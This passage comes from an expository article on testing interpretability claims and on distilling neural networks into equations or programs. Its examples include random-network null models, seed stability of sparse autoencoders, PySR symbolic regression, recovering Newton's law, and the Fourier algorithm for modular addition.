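where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

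The control in *InterPLM* showed the same pattern. Features of the shuffled protein model matched single types of amino acid but no biological concepts. Expert labels distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one because a feature could be easy to describe and still not match them. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can find learned features, but their evidence suggests that a high average description score doesn't prove an SAE has done so.

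### Null models and control tasks for probes

A comparison with random networks can give an ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if there is nothing to find. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A Bonferroni correction across all 12 layers of BERT requires a p-value of at most about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

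*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses 100 random networks to re-examine three results from linear probes:

| Model and property | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, whether a film review is positive | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| BERT, parts of speech | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better |
| Pythia 160M, latitude and longitude of named places | Much better, even before the first layer | The last layers are better |

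BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result on film reviews. Words such as "awful" identify many negative reviews, and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to use them. The difference between BERT and the random networks also grew in later layers, so a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it.

For places, the choice of null model matters. Pythia's trained token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, already predict location with an R² of about 0.45. The random networks keep these embeddings, and their random layers reduce R² to 0.38 by the end, while trained layers raise it slightly. The comparison therefore measures what the later layers add, not how much geography the whole model learned. Another null model rotates the activations at random. It is useless for testing a linear probe, because the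 probe can rotate its weights to match, but it suits claims about individual neurons.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also testing a probe on a control task, in which every word has a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. No network has learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%. Its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scored 95% and 70% would have a selectivity of 25 points and provide better evidence about the network.

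### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and only the seeds differed.

They then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30% of them.

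The threshold affects these figures. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a similarity of about 0.15, so a pair at 0.5 fails the test but is much more similar than chance would explain. The type of SAE also matters. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the ordinary sparsity penalty instead of TopK, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the ordinary penalty gives more stable features. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

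They attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). These solutions may sometimes be equally good. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, three directions 120° apart can rebuild every point, using two at a time. Rotating all three by 60° gives a dictionary that works exactly as well, although no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the other. The real structure is the circle, so neither dictionary is the true one.

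If activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, the problem can disappear. Heap and colleagues tested this on data generated from 512 known feature directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. The SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly when the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. This is a best case, because the data had the structure that SAEs assume.

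A feature that appears under only one seed can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but each SAE evidently misses some features that another finds, so a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful either, since every seed could find the same single-token features in a random network. Comparing two SAEs trained on one network also tests only the SAE. Finding out whether a feature is an accident of the network's own training requires training several networks.

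### Circuits that pass the same tests

If a test can't distinguish between two explanations, even unlimited data and perfect agreement between seeds won't show which is right. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, the part of the network that does the task. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output is still right.

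| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test, which covers only the first two columns of outputs. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Setting each neuron to 1 identifies the right circuit, because only the one with both neurons then matches the network.

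In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than one explanation can fit the same trained network. They taught networks simple logical rules and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Even among the smallest circuits that reproduced the behaviour, many were incompatible with each other. Because the search was exhaustive, a better search method wouldn't have removed the ambiguity.

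Large networks also have redundant parts. Richer interventions can distinguish between the candidate explanations, as in the table, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will do so. If none do, researchers should report every explanation that fits.

### Causal abstraction and maps that do the work

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher maps each step of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then copies that part from one run into another. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 5 and on 3 + 4 + 6, and copies the activations mapped to S from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the second run should now output 3 + 6 = 9. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share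 of such swaps that give the predicted output.

In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function. Under mild assumptions, any network can then be aligned with any algorithm. They also got perfect alignment scores for randomly initialised models on a language task that the models couldn't do.

For example, suppose a layer only copies two bits, a and b, and later layers output 1 if the bits differ. A researcher claims that the copying layer has already compared the bits and stores the result as E, which is 1 if they match. The claim is false, but an unrestricted map can make it pass the test. The map reads E by comparing the two bits and changes E by flipping b. The output then changes exactly as the researcher predicted, because the map has done the comparison that the researcher credited to the layer.

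More generally, if different inputs produce different activations, each activation identifies its input, so a powerful map can compute the algorithm itself and return an activation that leads to the desired output. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this in the example, because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and a linear map could miss a quantity stored along a curve. Whatever kind of map is chosen, testing the same kind on random networks is a useful check.

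### Fixing the prediction first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes what a researcher has to specify for such a test to have a definite answer. There must be a set of questions q about the network, such as what it outputs if A is set to 1, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how far an answer is wrong. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

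The explanation is identifiable if only one allowed candidate has the lowest error. Asking more questions can only reduce the number of candidates that fit perfectly. The lowest error may still be high, in which case none of the allowed explanations is good.

The framework doesn't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour a preferred answer, so it helps to fix the questions before seeing the results. One reason comes from neuroscience, where different research groups have reached different conclusions from the same brain-scan data. The nuclear physics study followed the weaker practice, matching changes in the helix to terms of the formula after seeing what the changes did. With a new network, the researchers could now predict the effects first.

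An intervention also needs a null model. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on chest X-rays between images, and used swaps of random patches as the null model. Without the random patches, the large effect of swapping the letters might only have shown that the networks react strongly to any pasted patch.

### Rediscovering known traits

A scientist can't check a new discovery against a known answer, but can first test the method on a question whose answer is known. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) did this with DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels. They trained SAEs on its activations and used human labels only afterwards.

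For ordinary photographs, they looked for the single feature that best marked each kind of object, such as a person or a toilet. An ordinary SAE had a reasonably good feature for 26% of the kinds, compared with 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for k-means, which sorts activations into clusters. A Matryoshka SAE with TopK reached 58%. The SAEs had an advantage over principal component analysis because they had 16,384 features and it had only 256, but k-means had 16,384 clusters and still did badly. On photographs of fish, features matched seven of ten body parts. Parts that took up less of the images were harder to recover, so a search like this could easily miss a rare trait.

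The test closest to scientific practice used *Heliconius* butterflies. Some subspecies of *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, but biologists know subtle differences between them. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by

selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each subspecies and U/(n₁n₂) is the probability that a random image of one activates the feature more than a random image of the other. A probability of 0.9 gives a selectivity of 0.8. In all three pairs of subspecies, the top feature matched a known difference, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Of the top five in each pair, between three and five did. One image that strongly activated a feature turned out to be a mislabelled specimen.

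This is encouraging, but a co-author who already knew the traits judged the matches. Ranking thousands of features also repeats the salmon problem. With 100 images of each subspecies, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would have a selectivity of about 0.3 by chance. Shuffling the subspecies labels and repeating the ranking would give the right baseline. The features that matched nothing known, which a biologist would most want to follow up, might be new traits or differences in how people photographed the specimens. Beattie and colleagues do not claim a new discovery.

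### Can people tell what a feature responds to?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can judge a feature from the images that activate it, starting with a check of an older test. In the older test, people see some images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative images. Guessing would then give 50% accuracy, but people were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, probably because they ruled out the image that resembled the weak examples. When scores are measured relative to these baselines, the published ranking of the two networks reverses.

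Their own test shows a feature's most activating images, with heatmaps of where it is active, and asks people to click where it will be active in a new image. Let p be the share of pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and m the share below the average activation. The score is 0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

If m is 0.8, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.75 and one at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. This scoring puts features that cover small and large areas on the same scale. Other participants described features in words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

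| Model | Training | Median click score (%) | Confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst, so a researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they have. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and accuracy on visual tasks. They conclude that the two are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation with image classification accuracy was −0.48, which is compatible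 with a strong negative relationship or none. The clearest pattern was that people did better with features confined to small areas.

Stability across seeds was separate from the click score. At a looser threshold of 0.5, between 50% and 84% of each model's features reappeared in a second SAE, and DINOv2 had the highest share but the lowest click score. A low click score also does not show that a feature is an artefact, because the network may use a pattern that people have no word for, which is the kind a scientist might hope to discover.

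### Checks in order of strength

The checks below go from weakest to strongest, based on a judgement of how many alternative explanations each one removes. The later checks don't replace the earlier ones. For example, a researcher who tries thousands of interventions and reports the largest effect still needs to correct for the number of attempts.

1. The feature has a plausible description. Features of random networks often do too.
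2. Its link with a property survives a correction for the number of features tested, which makes noise an unlikely explanation.
3. It reappears with other seeds and, ideally, in separately trained networks, so it isn't an accident of one run.
4. People or a language model can predict where it will be active in new examples, and do worse when the examples they learn from are uninformative.
5. It does better than the same method applied to random networks or control labels. This rules out patterns that come only from the input, the network's design or the probe.
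6. The same procedure recovers planted features or known traits that the researchers withheld from it, and finds nothing comparable when they shuffle the labels.
7. Changing the feature changes the output in the way the researcher predicted beforehand, and by more than similar changes to other features.
8. The researcher finds an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different outputs, and the network's output agrees with only one of them.

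## Can what a network has learned be rewritten as an equation or a program?

A feature that passes every check above is still only one quantity inside a network, and the calculation that uses it is still encoded in the network's parameters. If someone could rewrite that calculation as a short equation or program, other people could read it, test it on new cases and connect it to existing theory.

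### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed formula, such as y = ax + b, and adjusts only the constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Kepler did this by hand when he found in Brahe's data that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Researchers have tried to automate this search since the 1970s. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that evolves formulas by repeatedly varying them and selecting the better ones.

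PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for a/(r·r) has five nodes, namely a division, the constant a, a multiplication and r twice. The search runs as follows:

1. Create 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as 3.2 + x.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population and compare them. The best one usually wins, but a worse one sometimes does, which keeps the population varied.
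3. Copy the winner and change a random part of it (mutation), or swap branches between two winners (crossover). The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
4. After many rounds, simplify the formulas and tune their constants with a standard optimiser.
5. Move some good formulas between populations and repeat.

Simplifying too often would keep the search from reaching some formulas. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to zero, but if it is left unsimplified, a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be useful. The tuning in step 4 matters because random changes would rarely produce a constant such as 6.67.

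The search is not guaranteed to find the best formula. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

### Choosing between three force laws

A longer formula can usually fit the data at least as well as a shorter one, so choosing by accuracy alone would favour very long formulas. PySR therefore keeps the most accurate formula of each length, and someone has to choose among them.

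Suppose a force measures 1.01 at distance 1, 0.24 at distance 2 and 0.07 at distance 4. The table compares three candidate laws, with a constant force as the starting point. The score is the fall in the logarithm of the error for each added node:

score = (ln E_previous − ln E) / (nodes added)

| Formula | Nodes | Best fit | Mean absolute error, E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = a | 1 | 0.24 | 0.313 | |
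| F = a/r | 3 | 1.01/r | 0.149 | 0.37 |
| F = a/r² | 5 | 1.01/r² | 0.0065 | 1.57 |
| F = a/r² + b | 7 | 1.003/r² + 0.007 | 0.0060 | 0.04 |

The inverse-square law is the best choice because its two extra nodes cut the error by a factor of 23. Adding b requires two more nodes and cuts the error by only 7%, which could easily come from fitting noise.

An older method adds a penalty for each node to a formula's error and selects the formula with the lowest total. A penalty of 0.01 per node also selects the inverse-square law here, but 0.0001 selects the longest formula and 0.1 selects the constant. The score doesn't require setting a penalty, but a formula with three free constants could fit three measurements exactly and get an infinite score, so a real search needs many more data points.

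Counting nodes is also just one way to measure simplicity. Cranmer points out that a formula containing a dilogarithm, a special function, may look ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR lets users set how much each function adds to a formula's complexity.

### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Symbolic regression becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by training a neural network and then fitting a formula to each of its parts, a method known as symbolic distillation. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions and the search has to try a billion formulas for each. Searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ pairs. A trained network supplies inputs and outputs for each function, so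 the two can be searched for separately, which means trying only two billion formulas.

They used a graph network, which treats bodies as points and their interactions as links between them. One small network, φ, computes a list of numbers called a message for each pair of bodies. The graph network adds up the messages that each body receives, and a second small network, ψ, turns the sum into the body's acceleration:

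mᵢⱼ = φ(body i, body j)

aᵢ = ψ(body i, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

The researchers trained such networks on simulations of four or eight particles under several force laws. The training did not require messages to represent forces. But if every message equals Af, where f is the true force and A is a fixed invertible matrix, then the messages add up to A times the total force, and ψ can undo A. If a network has limited message capacity, its messages should therefore tend to be forces, possibly rotated or stretched.

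To limit the room, the researchers either gave each message only as many numbers as the space has dimensions, or gave it 100 numbers with a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero. They then measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components predicted the main numbers in the messages. These are the R² values in two dimensions:

| Force | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
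|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a limit, the messages had almost no linear relation to the forces. The penalty worked for most forces but failed completely for those between electric charges.

Symbolic regression then recovered many of the laws. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, it described one number in the message as

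m ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) · m₂/r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances along two axes and m₂ is the mass of the other body. Since Δx/r³ is the x-component of an inverse-square force, this is Newton's law in mixed coordinates. The receiving body's own mass is missing because it cancels out of the acceleration. The search failed in other cases, mainly when the messages weren't compact.

### A formula for dark matter

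Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. They used data on 215,854 simulated halos to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which measures how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours.

With the penalty, the network's messages contained only one informative number. The distilled formula was

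δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

where M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavy, nearby halos count most. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed distance. The new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three, so it also had more freedom to fit.

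To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the whole process. They got a formula of the same form and fitted its constants only to the remaining halos.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network fitted its training data better than the formula did, but its error more than doubled on the denser halos, while the formula's error hardly rose. This is one test on one simulation, so it doesn't show that distilled formulas generally extrapolate better. Astronomers would also have to test the formula on real halos.

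### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. They took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from NASA's Horizons system, using 30 years of data for training and three for validation.

This time the network did not receive the masses. Each body had one adjustable number, and the network divided the sum of the body's messages by that number to get its acceleration. In Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so this number corresponds to the mass.

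PySR then received 500 examples of the network's messages and tried more than 100 million formulas. The one with the highest score was

F = −G · m₁m₂ · r/r³

where the r on top is the vector between the bodies and the r below is its length. This is Newton's law of gravity, and the fitted value of G was close to the true one. The network's masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the message network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

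The mass estimates remained least accurate for bodies that barely affect others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred from these data only through the body's pull on its neighbours. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons to pull on. A better network wouldn't solve this identifiability problem.

The network's predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months, while the formula's stayed closer. The formula doesn't reproduce the network's errors, so it can't be an exact description of what the network computes, and the result is better evidence about gravity than about the network.

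It is also an easier case than it sounds, because Horizons supplies calculated positions, not raw observations. The calculations already include gravity, and astronomers have fitted them to observations, so the method recovered the law behind very clean orbits.

The physics that the researchers built in also helped a great deal:

| Network | Built in | Left for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Force network (2020) | Bodies interact in pairs by one shared rule, the effects add up, and messages are compact. The masses and charges are known. | The form of the force |
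| Energy network (2020) | The total energy is a sum of terms for single particles and pairs, and it determines the motion through Hamilton's equations. | The form of the energy |
| Solar system network (2022) | Bodies interact in pairs by one shared rule, and the effects add up. Forces obey Newton's second and third laws. Only relative positions matter, and random rotations in training teach the network that no direction is special. | The form of the force, the constant G and the masses |

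Symbolic regression on the energy network recovered the correct law for electric charges, on which the penalty had failed. The transformer whose force predictions gave five meaningless formulas had no such structure. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because of their assumptions, and recommend treating high-scoring formulas as candidates for further experiments.

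### Turning a small network into Python

Some procedures are easier to write as a program with a loop than as an equation. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, which translates small recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network carries a summary of its input from one item to the next as a list of numbers called its hidden state. If the items are whole numbers, the hidden states may fall into separate clusters. The network then works like a finite state machine, which has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input.

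MIPS has four steps:

1. It looks for the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy on test data.
2. It rewrites the parameters in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. It works out which whole numbers or bits (zeros and ones) the clusters represent. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
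4. It finds short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of answer digit and carry. The program extracted from the network adds the way people do on paper. Given the current digits c and d and the incoming carry b, it outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are. For example, if c = d = 1 and b = 0, it outputs 0 and carries 1.

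MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison is a poor guide to today's language models, and it was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo saw a pair of ten-item lists, while each recurrent network trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. The researchers had also dropped any task that the recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS translated about half of the networks that had learned their tasks.

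Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table. Others occurred because the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most common number in a list. Large networks probably often store information this way. The networks here were tiny, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers.

Even a correct program can be hard to understand. For the task of adding the last five numbers, MIPS without step 2 produced a correct program, but its five variables started at values such as 198 and 483 and changed through sums that mixed them together, which obscured the method. With step 2, the program was also correct, and its method was clear because it stored the last five numbers and added them.

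### Four variables without names

The researchers who studied forces already knew that position and distance mattered. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find the relevant variables from video. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although a single pendulum's motion depends on only two, its angle and angular velocity.

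They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, passing the information through a much shorter list of numbers. They then estimated how many independent variables this list contained. If points fill a surface with d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small distance s of any point is proportional to sᵈ, so d is 2 if doubling s gives four times as many neighbours, and 4 if it gives 16 times as many.

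The estimates matched the known values of 4 for the double pendulum and 6 for a version with an elastic arm. Chen's team rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method used some knowledge of physics.

A second network then compressed the list to exactly that many numbers. For the double pendulum, four numbers were enough to predict the next frames, but the researchers couldn't identify all four. According to Cosmos, two correlated with the angles of the arms. IFLScience quotes Chen as saying that they compared the others with velocities, energies and various combinations, but "nothing seemed to match perfectly".

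In the study, a small network could calculate both angles from the four numbers with errors of about 10 degrees, and could estimate the angular velocities more roughly. The four numbers therefore contained much of the information in these familiar quantities, even though they didn't match them one by one. Columbia Engineering (2022) overstated the result when it announced the study under the headline "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics".

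The reason is mathematical. If θ and ω describe a pendulum's angle and angular velocity in suitable units, then p = θ + ω³ and q = ω describe its state equally well, because θ = p − q³. Any law about θ and ω has an equivalent in p and q, though usually a more complicated one. Training a network only to predict frames does not favor θ over p.

Later studies added such reasons. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) required the variables to change smoothly, which gave much more orderly motion. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) built general laws of mechanics into the network and no longer needed a separate estimate of the number of variables. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), one variable closely tracked a single pendulum's angle, but the paper warns that its variables don't directly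 correspond to standard quantities.

### The case for building structure in

If translation works best when researchers plan for it, they could make the model readable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. A separate explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than its model must be wrong in some cases. Rudin therefore prefers models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules that predicts from age and previous offences whether someone will be arrested again. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, but accepts different standards for tasks such as recognising handwriting.

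Her objection applies if people continue to rely on the network and treat the distilled formula as an explanation of how it reaches its outputs, but not if the formula replaces the network. The dark matter formula, for example, can be used without the graph network.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability studies the model rather than the world, so it can recover a real mechanism only if the model has learned one. Training for prediction doesn't ensure this, so they want training to encourage models to learn mechanisms.

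They call their proposed design a Mechanistic World Model. It would have three components:

- **Variables** describe the state of a system, such as positions and masses.
- **Mechanisms** are reusable rules that say how variables of certain types affect each other.
- **Structure** specifies which variables each mechanism applies to in a particular system.

For example, a single gravity mechanism could apply to the Sun and the Earth, and again to the Earth and the Moon. Training would minimise

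complexity of the variables and mechanisms + cost of combining them + prediction error in every system

The first term favours a small set of simple mechanisms, and the second favours reusing them across systems. The model would have to learn all three components together, because a variable is useful only if some simple mechanism applies to it.

Nobody has built such a model. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing methods on six properties, such as discovering variables and scaling, and none has all six. They cite one encouraging experiment for larger models, in which making attention sparse simplified the internal circuits of models with up to seven billion parameters. They also accept that ordinary predictive models might develop some of the desired properties through scale alone.

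Their evidence that ordinary training fails is mixed. They rely partly on a transformer trained on orbits, which did contain some information about forces. Liu and colleagues' networks are stronger evidence for this claim, since only the one restricted to two past positions represented forces precisely.

### When structure costs too much

That restriction also made the network's predictions worse. Building in structure can also exclude the right answer. A network that adds up forces between pairs can't directly represent a force that depends on three particles at once, and nuclear physicists need such forces to explain the binding of nuclei. Posner and colleagues report a similar trade-off in causal representation learning, where researchers try to find variables that obey causal rules. Its methods provably recover the right variables under certain conditions, but these conditions have mostly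 limited their success to artificial data.

According to the same paper, most successes of equation discovery are rediscoveries of known laws in isolated physical systems, and the method needs someone to supply the right variables. Distillation doesn't have to produce an equation. Researchers have distilled a simpler classifier from a network that detects Alzheimer's disease using DNA in blood, but a simpler classifier may still give no general law.

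A short formula may not exist. With M symbols, there are at most Mᴸ formulas of length L, so ten symbols give at most 10⁴⁰ formulas of length 40. But there are about 10³⁰⁸ rules that assign a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, so nearly all of them have no formula that short. The rules of nature aren't a random sample, and many physical laws are short, but there may be no short formula for how a cell or a storm behaves.

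Even for the planets, the shortest good formula isn't the most accurate description. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021) learned the interaction between bodies as a flexible curve instead of a formula. It reports predicting orbits more accurately than Newton's law does, including the rotation of Mercury's orbit. A search that favored short formulas strongly enough would have returned Newton's law and treated the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit as noise.

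## Can an explanation of a network be proved correct?

A formula or program taken from a network may match it on every test and still differ from it on untested inputs. A mathematical proof could rule this out, because it can cover every possible input. So far, researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks and narrow tasks. The best understood example is a network that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

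### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

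The researchers then worked out the network's method from its parameters and activations:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. For some whole number k and the angle w = 2πk/p, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines the two points using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

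3. It gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. It adds up the scores for several values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when c is the remainder of a + b divided by p.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, so that w is about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the one for 2, which is the remainder of 9. The scores for each answer are:

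| | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, but with all three values of k it leads by 3.5. For p = 113 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

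The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations that feed the output. The formula in step 3, summed over the five values of k, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values reduced the test error. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model uses the same identities. Still, 5% of the variance in the scores remained unexplained, and none of these measurements guarantees that the network is right on any particular input.

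### Clocks and pizzas

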